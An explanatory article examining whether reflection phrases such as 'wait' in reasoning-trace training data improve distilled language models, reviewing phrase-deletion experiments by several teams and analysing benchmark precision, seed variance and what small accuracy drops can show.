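# Do reflection phrases such as "wait" matter in reasoning training data, or only the structure of the reasoning?

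## Reasoning traces, reflection phrases and the question in dispute

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, known as a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. These traces are often very long. Reflection phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me check" appear throughout, usually near places where the model tests a result, drops an approach or starts again. A smaller model can learn this style by training on such traces, and its mathematics improves considerably as a result. It is less clear which part of the trace is responsible. Perhaps the phrases themselves matter, because a model that has just written "wait" is more likely to go back over its work. Or perhaps the gains come from the checking and the order of the steps, and the phrases only accompany them. Since early 2025 researchers have tried to find out, mostly by editing the training text and measuring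 how well the resulting model performs.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, contrast reasoning traces with ordinary chain of thought, which proceeds in linear steps to the answer. A reasoning trace also backtracks, verifies and tries other routes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, print two solutions to a problem that asks for how many integers n the expression √((log(n²) − (log n)²) / (log n − 3)) is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The short solution reaches two contradictory conditions, discards one and answers 100. The long one divides the number line at 1, 100 and 1,000, tries values in each interval, stops several times with "Wait, but" to question an endpoint, and correctly answers 901.

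### How a model learns to write a trace

In supervised fine-tuning, a model that can already produce text goes through further training on demonstrations, each of them a problem with a trace and an answer. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really comes next gets a higher one. For a problem x and a trace of tokens y₁, y₂, …, the quantity to make small is

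L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Take a demonstration that fits on one line:

> 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408.

The writer splits 24 into 20 and 4, gets 17 × 20 right and 17 × 4 wrong, adds the two, and then corrects the error. Training on this line raises the probability of "Wait" after "398", of "17 × 4" after "Wait", and of the corrected total. It also raises the probability of the original error. The formula weights every token equally, so the model learns the parts of the line that don't help along with those that do.

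Distillation is fine-tuning in which a student model learns to imitate traces written by another model, the teacher. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used 800,000 samples to train six students with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues used only 4,618 traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not ordinarily write long traces. The student's score on AIME 2024, a hard competition, rose from 16.7% to 40.0%. Its answers to the competition problems grew from an average of 825 tokens to more than 13,000, and the number of reflection phrases per answer rose from none to 143 by one of the paper's counts and 261 by another. The problem about integers appears again in the later conference version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), where the student answered 1 before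 fine-tuning and 901 afterwards, writing "Wait" and "Actually" along the way. Accuracy, length and phrases all rose together, so before-and-after figures of this kind cannot show which of them mattered.

Zero-RL, short for reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning on traces beforehand, does without demonstrations altogether. DeepSeek-AI started from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and had it attempt each question 16 times. A program rewarded correct final answers and a required layout, and nothing else. Each attempt then received an advantage

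Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is the reward for that attempt and the mean and deviation run over all 16. Training made the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at 17 × 24 end in 408 and earn 1, and that the others earn 0 (leaving the layout aside). The right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. A "wait" inside a right attempt gains along with everything else in it, whether or not it helped. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, and its use of "wait" rose suddenly during training, in what DeepSeek-AI called an "aha moment".

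Many models combine the two routes. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including DeepScaleR-1.5B, whose developers applied reinforcement learning to a student model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. These models may well have learned to write "wait" from the teacher, so they are poor evidence of what reward alone produces.

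### Phrase, act and structure

The word "Wait" in the line about 17 × 24 is a reflection phrase. Recomputing 17 × 4 is an act of reflection, which means checking, doubting or revising earlier work. The second sentence keeps the 340 from the first and replaces the 58, and this dependence is part of the trace's structure. Researchers often treat the phrase and the act as the same thing when they count. DeepSeek-AI asked three experts for reflective words and chose ten, including "but", "however" and "evaluate". It treated a five- to sevenfold increase in these words during training as a growth in reflective behaviour. Li and colleagues' list also includes "But". *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) counts a whole response as reflective if it contains a single expression from a list.

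Reflection phrases are easy to count, but the counts err in both directions. A model can correct itself without using one, as in "17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408". It can also write "Wait, that's interesting", an example from *Oops, Wait* (2026), without checking anything.

Even when the phrase introduces a check, the check may change nothing. *Oops, Wait* sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the point at which the probability of the answer jumps. The model is typically still reworking the problem before that point, and afterwards it is rechecking or restating a result it already has. The long solution to the problem about integers contains three more "waits" after 901 first appears, and the number stays the same. This seems to be the usual case. *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight reasoning models on five mathematical benchmarks, found that reflections mostly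 confirm an earlier answer and seldom correct it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise describes reflection after an answer as mostly shallow self-monitoring. Yet when the researchers deliberately elicited fuller reflection, it corrected 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had previously failed. The quality of reflection evidently varies a great deal, and counting phrases does not measure it.

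Structure is harder to pin down because researchers define it differently. Li and colleagues count reflection, self-validation and backtracking (abandoning a line of work and returning to an earlier point) as part of a trace's global structure, and the phrases as local content. Lippmann and Yang count the frequency of backtracking as style, along with the length of the trace and the phrases themselves. They call the phrases pivots and sort them by function, from "Wait", for noticing an error, to "Now I see how", for drawing ideas together. A finding that structure matters and a finding that style matters may therefore be in good part about the same sentences.

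### Four edits to one demonstration

An experimenter who wants to separate these ingredients can edit the demonstration before training. The line about 17 × 24 allows four instructive edits.

| Edit | What the student now reads | What the edit removes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the word | 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. 17 × 4 is 68, so 408. | The phrase |
| Delete the correcting sentence | 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. | The phrase, the check, the right answer and about half the length |
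| Reorder the steps | Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408. 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. | The dependence of the correction on the error |
| Reword the correction | 17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398. Since 17 × 4 = 68, the total is 340 + 68 = 408. | The phrase and the conversational tone |

A researcher who removes "wait" by cutting every sentence that contains it also removes the correction. In a longer trace, later lines would still use 408, but nothing would show where the number came from. Reordering keeps every word but puts "Wait" at the start, before there is anything to doubt, and leaves the wrong number at the end.

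### Three hypotheses

The phrase may trigger the check. Li and colleagues mention this as "one theory" before they test it, and Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, likewise treat it as a conjecture to examine. The mechanism is simple enough. A language model computes each token from the tokens before it, so once "Wait" is on the page it is part of the input for everything that follows. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on self-correction as a figure of speech, explains that the words "wait, let me reconsider" shift probability towards other lines of reasoning even if no inner change of mind lies behind them. The hypothesis amounts to the claim that

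p(check | text so far, "Wait") > p(check | text so far),

and that a student needs the phrase in its training data to acquire the habit of checking. A triggered check need not succeed, of course. The same essay cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models often failed to correct their reasoning without some signal from outside.

On another view, the phrase is only a sign that something in the model's internal state has already started a check, which would go ahead without the word. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) identified a small set of internal features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Intervening on many of these features produced distinct patterns of reasoning, such as starting again from the beginning, recalling earlier knowledge or double-checking. Some of the cause therefore comes before the word,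 but the word may still contribute, because the same features affect both the word and the reasoning after it.

The style hypothesis concerns what a student model takes from its teacher. Lippmann and Yang ask whether distilled models learn to reason or mainly copy the style of the teacher's traces, which are long and conversational and often backtrack. They observed that longer traces went with better results, which suggests that copying the style could help by making the student write more before it answers. They do not claim that style alone is enough, since the traces they used also contained correct reasoning.

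To compare the hypotheses, a researcher trains one student on intact demonstrations and another on demonstrations with one of the edits made throughout, then tests both on the same new problems. The table shows how the second student should perform relative to the first.

| Edit | The phrase triggers the check | The phrase is only a sign | The student copies a style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only the word | Clear loss | No loss | Small loss, since most of the manner survives |
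| Delete the correcting sentence | Clear loss | Clear loss | Loss, because traces become shorter and plainer |
| Reorder the steps | Little loss, since the phrase survives | Clear loss | Little loss if style means wording and length |
| Reword the correction | Clear loss | No loss | Loss to the extent that the new wording flattens the manner |

Deleting the correcting sentence is the least informative edit, because all three hypotheses predict a loss. Deleting the word or rewording the correction can distinguish the trigger hypothesis from the view that the phrase is only a sign. The predictions in the style column are the least certain, because they depend on what counts as style. If style includes how often a trace backtracks, a reworded correction keeps much of it. Reordering should hurt after all if style also covers the order in which a trace moves from exploring to verifying.

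A student model trained on demonstrations without "wait" still practices going straight from "398" to "17 × 4", so the trigger hypothesis is true only if this step is harder to learn without a word in between. A weaker claim is that "wait" helps a model that has already learned to use it, which could be true even if deleting the word from training data did not hurt performance. Experiments that append "Wait" to a trained model's output to make it reason for longer are relevant to the weaker claim.

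### Benchmarks and scores

Most of the experiments measure accuracy on the same few sets of competition math problems, where a program can check the final answer against the known one.

| Benchmark | Problems | Effect of one problem on the score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 points |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 points |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 points |
| OlympiadBench, English text-only mathematics | 674 | 0.15 points |
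| Comp-Math-24-25 | 256 | 0.4 points |

MATH500 is a subset of the larger MATH collection. AIME and AMC are American school competitions, and the 30 AIME problems come from that year's two exams. Du and colleagues use Comp-Math-24-25, which draws on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT competitions.

*OlympiadBench* (2024) covers mathematics and physics in two languages, and some of its problems include images. The *OlympiadBench* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, lists 8,476 problems in total. Only 674 of them are English mathematics competition problems with no image and a definite answer. *When2Think* (2026) uses this subset, while *CoRT* (2025) reports 675 problems. Li and colleagues give no number, but their project's code repository, NovaSky-AI's *SkyThought* (2025), labels the test "Math, EN" and lists a score of 59.79%. That score matches 403 problems out of 674,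 and no whole number out of 675 gives the same percentage.

Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, it can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with one sampled answer. DeepSeek-AI estimates it by sampling several answers to each problem, 64 for AIME, and averaging their correctness. Pass@k is more lenient. Skywork, a developer of open reasoning models, explains that a problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. Maj@64, which DeepSeek-AI calls cons@64, is the share of problems for which the most common of 64 answers is correct.

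Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at 17 × 24 and answers 408 in 20 of them, 398 in 12, and various other numbers in the rest. Its pass@1 on this problem is 20/64, or about 31%, and it gets full credit on both pass@64 and maj@64. If 398 had come up 25 times, the model would have failed maj@64, but its pass@1 and pass@64 would have stayed the same. After fine-tuning on just 20 traces, Du and colleagues' model scored 17.10% on pass@1 and 27.73% on maj@64 on Comp-Math-24-25. A habit of checking that catches slips like 58 for 68 could raise pass@1 without changing pass@64, since at least one of the 64 attempts would probably have reached the right answer anyway.

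## Training on demonstrations with the phrases deleted

The most direct way to test whether a student model needs reflection phrases in its demonstrations is to delete them. Li and colleagues did this in February 2025 with thousands of traces, and Du and colleagues, a team led from Nvidia, did it that July with 50. Both teams used traces from QwQ-32B-Preview to train a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Deleting the phrases did little harm to the student's performance in either experiment, and both teams concluded that the structure of a trace matters more than its phrases.

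### Deletion from 4,618 traces

Li and colleagues read solutions from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 and listed twelve reflection phrases. Four are single words ("Wait", "Hmm", "But" and "Alternatively"). Five introduce a check ("Let me check", "Let me verify", "Let me just double-check", "Just to make sure" and "Just to be thorough"), and three introduce something new ("Let me try another", "Maybe I can consider" and "Maybe I should consider").

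These may not be exactly the phrases they deleted. They give "let me think again" as an example when describing the deletion, but it is not on the list. They also mention "However" and "Actually" elsewhere as words the student uses when it reflects, and neither is listed. Some reflection phrases therefore probably remained even in the data with 100% deletion.

The team had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, find the sentences containing the phrases, then removed 20%, 50% or 100% of them at random. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version of the 4,618 traces, using the same settings.

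| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 54.2 | 0% |
| Intact traces | 89.2 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 | 100% |
| 20% deleted | 87.2 | 33.3 | 72.5 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 67% |
| 50% deleted | 87.6 | 36.7 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 97% |
| 100% deleted | 86.6 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 63.0 | 72% |

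The last column does not appear in the paper. It compares each student's improvement over the untrained model with the improvement from intact traces:

share kept = (average after deletion − untrained average) / (average with intact traces − untrained average).

For full deletion this is (62.95 − 54.15) / (66.30 − 54.15), or 8.80 / 12.15, which is about 72%.

The calculation uses a corrected baseline. Li and colleagues print 56.7 as the untrained average in their results table, but the four scores in that row average 54.2, the figure they give elsewhere in the paper, in a passage on how much training data a student needs. Both numbers reappear in the later conference version. With the printed baseline, full deletion would seem to keep only about two thirds of the gain, making the phrases look slightly more important than they were. One of the four scores is also in some doubt. NovaSky-AI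 reports 81.4 for the untrained model on MATH500 in its code repository, compared with the paper's 84.8. Using 81.4 would raise the share of the gain kept after full deletion to 74%.

Averaging the benchmarks creates a larger uncertainty, because an unweighted average gives one AIME problem as much influence as 22 OlympiadBench problems. If the OlympiadBench scores refer to the usual 674 problems, the four tests contain 1,244 problems. The untrained student solved about 777 of them, the student trained on intact traces 883, and the student trained with all the phrases deleted 841. By this count, full deletion keeps only 60% of the gain from intact traces, while 50% deletion keeps 82% and 20% deletion keeps 72%. Most of the loss from full deletion is on OlympiadBench, where that student solved about 27 fewer problems than the one trained on intact traces. It solved 13 fewer on MATH500 and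 2 fewer on AIME, and did equally well on AMC.

Deleting more of the phrases did not consistently lower scores further. The average score fell by 4.0 points when a fifth of the phrases were deleted, 0.4 when half were, and 3.3 when all were. If each phrase contributed a little to what the student model learns, the 50% version should have done worse than the 20% version. But Li and colleagues trained each student only once, so chance may account for much of the difference between the three.

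The partial deletions are a weak test of the idea that the phrase triggers the check. The student trained on intact traces wrote an average of 143 listed phrases per AIME answer. If a student writes these phrases about as often as they appear in its training data, one trained with half of them deleted would still write roughly 70 per answer. Its training data would still contain plenty of examples of what usually follows "Wait". Only the version with 100% deletion comes close to removing those examples.

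### Words or whole sentences

Li and colleagues don't make clear whether they deleted only the keywords or the whole sentences containing them. They used GPT-4o-mini to locate those sentences, then chose to "randomly remove a fraction of them", where "them" could mean either. Deleting whole sentences would also remove checks, as in the example of 17 × 24.

In the long solution to the problem about integers, which the team prints in full, eleven sentences begin with "Wait" or "But". Deleting only those words would leave the mathematics unchanged, but deleting the sentences would remove, among other things, the remark that n = 1 makes the logarithm zero and so needs separate attention. The trace would then go from one list of intervals to a longer one without explanation. The solution would still keep much of its checking. The trial values n = 10 and n = 10,000, which the writer uses to test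 whole intervals, are in sentences with no listed phrase.

Most of the wording suggests that only the phrases were deleted, not whole sentences. The team labels the three rows "Removed keywords", writes of removing "such keywords", and counts the edit among those that preserve the overall structure of the trace. But the team used GPT-4o-mini for the edit, and an ordinary text search could have deleted twelve fixed phrases. The model may have distinguished a "But" that signals doubt from an ordinary "but", or it may have picked out whole sentences for deletion. The conference version uses the same ambiguous sentence.

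The code does not settle the matter either. NovaSky-AI's README for the repository describes directories for preparing data, training, evaluation and reinforcement learning, and refers readers to a blog post about an earlier model, Sky-T1, for most of the details. The README mentions no script for deleting phrases from traces.

If the team deleted words, the result is fairly strong evidence that a student does not need most of the usual phrases. If it deleted sentences, the student also lost many of its examples of checking, yet kept 60% to 72% of the gain. That would be even stronger evidence against the trigger hypothesis. It would also raise a problem for Li and colleagues' own conclusion, because they regard reflection and backtracking as part of the structure that makes the traces work.

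### Deletion from 50 traces

Du and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale. They took 50 problems from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had QwQ-32B-Preview attempt each one 512 times. For each problem they kept one correct solution of around 3,000 tokens. Their student was the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which, unlike Li and colleagues' student, had not been trained to follow instructions. They trained it for 50 steps with every solution in every batch, so training used each solution 50 times.

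The deletion test used the same 50 solutions with the ten most frequent reflection phrases removed. The paper does not list all ten, but gives "but wait" and "maybe I can consider" as examples. For evaluation, each student gave 64 answers to every problem in Comp-Math-24-25.

The student trained on traces with the phrases deleted scored 18.70% on pass@1, and the student trained on intact traces scored 19.29%, a difference of about 97 correct answers out of 16,384. On maj@64 they scored 33.20% and 33.59%, a difference of one problem out of 256 (85 against 86).

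Du and colleagues do not report the base model's unaided performance. The closest baseline they report is the base model with 20 of the traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning, which scored 5.38% on pass@1 and 13.28% on maj@64. Measured from that baseline, the student trained without the phrases kept 96% of the gain on pass@1 and 98% on maj@64. These shares are higher than any reasonable reading of Li and colleagues' result for full deletion, although the two studies' baselines are not equivalent.

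Du and colleagues seem to have deleted only the phrases and kept the rest of each sentence, judging by the length of the training traces. Deletion shortened the average trace by 154 tokens, from 3,433 to 3,279. Li and colleagues trained a student model on traces from the same teacher, and its MATH500 answers averaged 3,551 tokens and contained an average of 32 phrases from their list of twelve. At that rate, a trace of 3,433 tokens would contain about 31 phrases, and each deletion would have removed about five tokens. That is about the length of "but wait" or "maybe I can consider" with its punctuation, and shorter than most sentences. The estimate assumes that Du and colleagues' ten phrases are about as common as Li and colleagues' twelve.

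The deletion test was one of twelve experiments in which Du and colleagues varied the training set but always used 50 examples. The table lists them in order of pass@1.

| Set of 50 examples | Pass@1 | Maj@64 | Average tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 tokens each | 23.30% | 34.77% | 6,049 |
| About 8,000 tokens each | 22.25% | 37.11% | 7,898 |
| About 4,000 tokens each | 21.82% | 33.98% | 4,008 |
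| Wrong final answers | 21.21% | 33.59% | 3,303 |
| Easy problems | 21.20% | 31.64% | 3,320 |
| 10 problems, 5 solutions each | 21.19% | 33.20% | 3,445 |
| Problems of medium difficulty | 20.95% | 34.38% | 3,822 |
| 25 problems, 2 solutions each | 20.87% | 33.59% | 3,729 |
| About 2,000 tokens each | 19.67% | 26.95% | 2,421 |
| Hard problems | 19.38% | 35.94% | 3,334 |
| 50 problems, 1 solution each (intact) | 19.29% | 33.59% | 3,433 |
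| The same 50 solutions without the phrases | 18.70% | 33.20% | 3,279 |

Du and colleagues count a student as having learned to reason if it clearly outperforms a much larger model that does not write long traces. Their comparison model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, scored 11.72% on pass@1 and 16.14% on maj@64. All twelve students beat it on both measures.

The phrase-free set has the lowest pass@1 of the twelve, and the intact set it came from has the second lowest. Most of the gap between the phrase-free set and the top of the table existed before any phrases were deleted. The other ten students are not a fair comparison for judging the effect of deletion, because they learned from different solutions and, in some cases, from a different selection of problems. On maj@64, the phrase-free set ties for ninth place.

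When Du and colleagues trained on the 50 intact traces for 100 steps instead of 50, pass@1 fell to 18.60% and maj@64 to 31.64%, both lower than for the student trained without the phrases. Changing the number of training steps, which has nothing to do with the content of the traces, therefore made at least as much difference as removing the ten most common phrases.

Du and colleagues conclude from the deletion test that reasoning ability is "not primarily driven by the presence of such keywords", which is a fair reading of their numbers. They also credit the underlying structure of the demonstrations, but the evidence for this is weaker. They did not reorder the steps or remove the checks in any of the twelve sets. Instead, they reason by elimination that because correctness, difficulty, variety and phrases all mattered little, whatever the sets still had in common must be responsible. They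 present this as a hypothesis in the introduction, but in the conclusion they write that they have identified structural consistency as a key factor.

The paper's table does not rule out trace length as an alternative explanation. The three sets with the longest traces have the three highest pass@1 scores, and maj@64 rises from 26.95% at about 2,000 tokens to 37.11% at about 8,000. Deleting the phrases shortened the traces by less than 5%, so a student model trained without them could gain nearly as much from learning to write at length as one trained on the original traces.

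### A rewriting test with the opposite conclusion

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, also removed reflection phrases from training data, but to make the student worse. They wanted companies to be able to show users a model's reasoning without letting competitors train on it. A small model rewrote each trace by removing what they call self-talk, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moving the conclusion of each stretch of reasoning before the steps that support it. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.17% on AIME 2024 when trained on intact traces and 46.88% when trained on rewritten ones.

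Their case for removing self-talk rests on how training works. The size of the update that a single token causes depends on how probable the model already thought it was. If p is the probability of the correct token y, and the sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary, the squared size of the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is

Σᵢ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y.

If the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest thinly over many others, the expression is about 0.01. With a probability of 0.1, it is about 0.81, roughly eighty times as large. Ding and colleagues found that students assign unusually low probabilities to "Hmm" and "Wait", and that these probabilities stay below average throughout training. They infer that such words disproportionately influence what the student learns, even though they carry little information about the problem.

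That is a good reason to expect the phrases to affect training, but it doesn't show that they improve reasoning. A large update at "Wait" mainly teaches the student when to write "Wait". The persistently low probabilities may just mean that the word is hard to predict, since a writer can stop to double-check at almost any point. If so, deleting it could avoid many large updates that never make the student good at predicting it.

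The drop of 7.3 points also reflects both changes to the traces. Moving conclusions ahead of their supporting steps changes the structure, and the team chose this edit because a model struggles to state a correct result before working it out. In the running example, the student would read that the answer is 408 before seeing either product. Li and colleagues would predict a loss from this edit whether or not the phrases matter.

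On the same AIME benchmark, the score of Li and colleagues' student model fell from 40.0% to 33.3% after full deletion. The other team describes its similar loss of 7.3 points as a significant degradation, while Li and colleagues average their 6.7-point loss with three smaller changes and describe the result as little impact. They were comparing that result with the effect of shuffling all the steps, which lowered the average by 10.2 points. On a test with only 30 problems, a loss of either 6.7 or 7.3 points is about two problems.

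### What the phrase-free students wrote

Neither Li and colleagues nor Du and colleagues report how often the students trained without the phrases used them in their own answers. Li and colleagues do report these counts, along with answer lengths, for the students whose training traces had steps deleted, inserted or shuffled. Du and colleagues report only accuracy for their students. Neither team counted how often the students checked their work, which would have required a person to read the answers or a model to label them.

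The phrases probably did become rare. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote almost none before training, so it would have had to learn them from the demonstrations. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* that student models copy such habits closely. They blended the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that answers briefly to make a series of teachers that used fewer and fewer words like "wait" and "recheck". They then trained small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on the teachers' solutions. In all nine combinations of student and blended pair, the student's use of these words followed the teacher's.

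Kim and colleagues found the same copying in two model families besides Qwen2.5. This is a useful addition, because every student in the deletion tests and in Ding and colleagues' experiments is a Qwen2.5 model. Kim and colleagues' experiment is not a deletion test, however, because the solutions became shorter as the words disappeared. It also provides little evidence about gains in reasoning, since most of the students scored below their untrained versions.

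A few missed phrases in the training data could still matter. Li and colleagues do not report how accurately GPT-4o-mini identified the phrases. If it missed one in twenty and the student model copied the rate at which the remaining phrases appeared, the student would write about seven listed phrases per AIME answer.

Other words could also have taken the place of the deleted phrases. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) lists the most common reflection words of three other reasoning models. "Maybe" is on all three lists, "however" is on two, and "hold on" is on one. Li and colleagues' list has none of these except in longer phrases that begin with "Maybe". In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers took models that had already finished training and blocked "wait" where the model gave it a low probability. They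 found that other words could still introduce a reflection where one was needed. A student that never reads "Wait" may similarly learn to begin its checks with "However".

Counting the checks and reflection phrases in the student's outputs would help explain why removing the phrases from its training data reduced accuracy only slightly. If the student wrote "17 × 24 = 398" and then recomputed 17 × 4 without announcing it, that would favour the view that the phrase is only a sign of checking. If it wrote "However" before recomputing, the experiment would only have replaced one trigger with another. If it had largely stopped checking but kept most of its accuracy, checking would matter less to these benchmarks than either team supposes.

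## What a small drop after deletion can and cannot show

When Li and colleagues deleted all the listed phrases, the student's average score fell by 3.3 points, and they concluded that the phrases "do not fundamentally impact" its reasoning. A small drop supports this conclusion only if the scores are precise enough to rule out a large drop. Accuracy must also reflect what the student learned, which it may not, because a student could stop checking its work without losing many points.

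### How precise the scores are

Treat each problem as a coin toss that the student wins with probability p. Over n problems, the share it solves has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which is roughly how far the score would typically move if the test contained a different set of similar problems. For the student trained on intact traces, which solved 40% of the 30 AIME problems, this is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or 8.9 points. The table applies the formula to the other scores that Li and colleagues report, taking OlympiadBench to have its usual 674 problems.

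| Benchmark | Intact traces | Standard error | All phrases deleted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.2 | 1.4 | 86.6 | 1.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 8.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 6.6 | 77.5 | 6.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.5 | 1.9 | 54.4 | 1.9 |
| Average of the four | 66.3 | 2.8 | 63.0 | 2.8 |

The standard error of the average is ¼√(1.4² + 8.9² + 6.6² + 1.9²), or 2.8 points. AIME and AMC account for 96% of its variance, although they contain 70 of the 1,244 problems.

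If the two students' results were independent, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points. A 95% interval around the observed drop would then run from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 4. Training on intact traces raised the average by only 12 points, so the averages are compatible with deletion having no effect or removing nine tenths of the benefit.

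Four points is probably too pessimistic, because both students took the same tests. A problem that both solve, or both miss, adds nothing to the difference between them. If b is the number of problems that only the first student solved and c the number that only the second solved, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

On AIME, the two students solved 12 and 10 problems. If their results differed on only two problems, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be 4.6 points. If their results were independent, they would differ on about 14 problems, and the standard error would be 12.4 points. The published tables contain only totals, so the actual number is unknown.

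The evidence for a drop is stronger when every problem counts equally. The student trained without the phrases solved about 42 fewer of the 1,244 problems. The standard error of that difference is about 22 problems, even if the two students' results are treated as independent. The choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain a loss of nearly two standard errors.

All of Li and colleagues' AIME scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, which suggests that each student gave one answer per problem. Single answers are unreliable on tests this small. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1, with the largest on AIME and AMC. (Independent answers to 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure may be a range.) They recommend averaging at least ten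 runs. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 2 to 6 points on AIME 2024 with eight answers per problem, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32.

Du and colleagues' comparison is much more precise, because they averaged 64 answers per problem. Randomly sampling answers adds a standard error of at most 0.3 points to each pass@1 score and 0.4 points to the difference. For these problems, the drop of 0.6 points has a 95% interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 0.3. Fine-tuning raised pass@1 by about 14 points over the base model with examples in its prompt, so the loss is at most about a tenth of that gain. On accuracy, the experiment with 50 traces is therefore stronger evidence than the one with 4,618. It is less certain how well the result carries over to other problems. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026),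 a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, points out that repeated runs on a fixed set of questions leave out the error that comes from the choice of questions.

### Variation between training runs

All these calculations assume that a second training run would produce the same student. But Li and colleagues trained each student only once, and Du and colleagues report no repeat runs.

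*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) shows how much the random seed alone can change a model's score. The researchers fine-tuned language models on reasoning traces in Greek and compared different training data and schedules. They then trained one version three times, changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the small set of parameters they were training. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any of the differences the researchers had been trying to explain.

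With that much variation, a single pair of runs says little about a drop of 3.3 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs per version that would detect a true difference Δ nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% threshold:

n ≥ 2((1.96 + 1.28)σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Setting σ to 4.4 and Δ to 3.3 gives about 37 runs with the phrases and 37 without.

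Scores on competition mathematics may vary less between training runs. The low Greek score came mainly from a collapse on logic questions, and that student also left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses. The self-distillation study found a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across three training runs. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods on 14 benchmarks, using the same three seeds for both. One method scored 3.15 points higher on average (95% interval 1.64 to 4.65). Six training runs were enough to establish a difference about as large as Li and colleagues' drop because the gap was similar for every seed.

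Li and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much scores vary in their setting. If the amount deleted made no difference, their three deletion runs would be repeats of one experiment, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of 2.7 points, and the observed drop was 3.3. Three scores are far too few for a reliable estimate, and scores on individual benchmarks varied more. They also fine-tuned the student on 17,000 QwQ samples twice, once adjusting all its parameters and once using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The two scores were within about a point of each other on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, but on AMC they were 70.0 and 90.0.

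Du and colleagues' setup leaves less room for chance during training. Every batch contained all 50 traces, so shuffling could not change which examples the student saw at each step, and they don't mention adding any parameters with random starting values. But the choice of traces was partly random. Repeating the experiment with other solutions to the same problems would show whether the phrases matter more in some traces than in others.

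### How a student could check without the phrase

Suppose that more exact measurements confirmed that deletion costs almost nothing. It still wouldn't follow that "Wait" does nothing in a model that has learned to use it. Consider the moment after a model has written 17 × 24 = 398. It may write the phrase or not, and in either case it may check the result or not. The overall probability of a check is

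P(check) = P(phrase) × P(check | phrase) + P(no phrase) × P(check | no phrase).

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the model writes the phrase 30% of the time and checks with probability 0.9 after writing it and 0.05 otherwise. The overall probability of a check is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305, and the phrase comes before nearly nine in ten checks.

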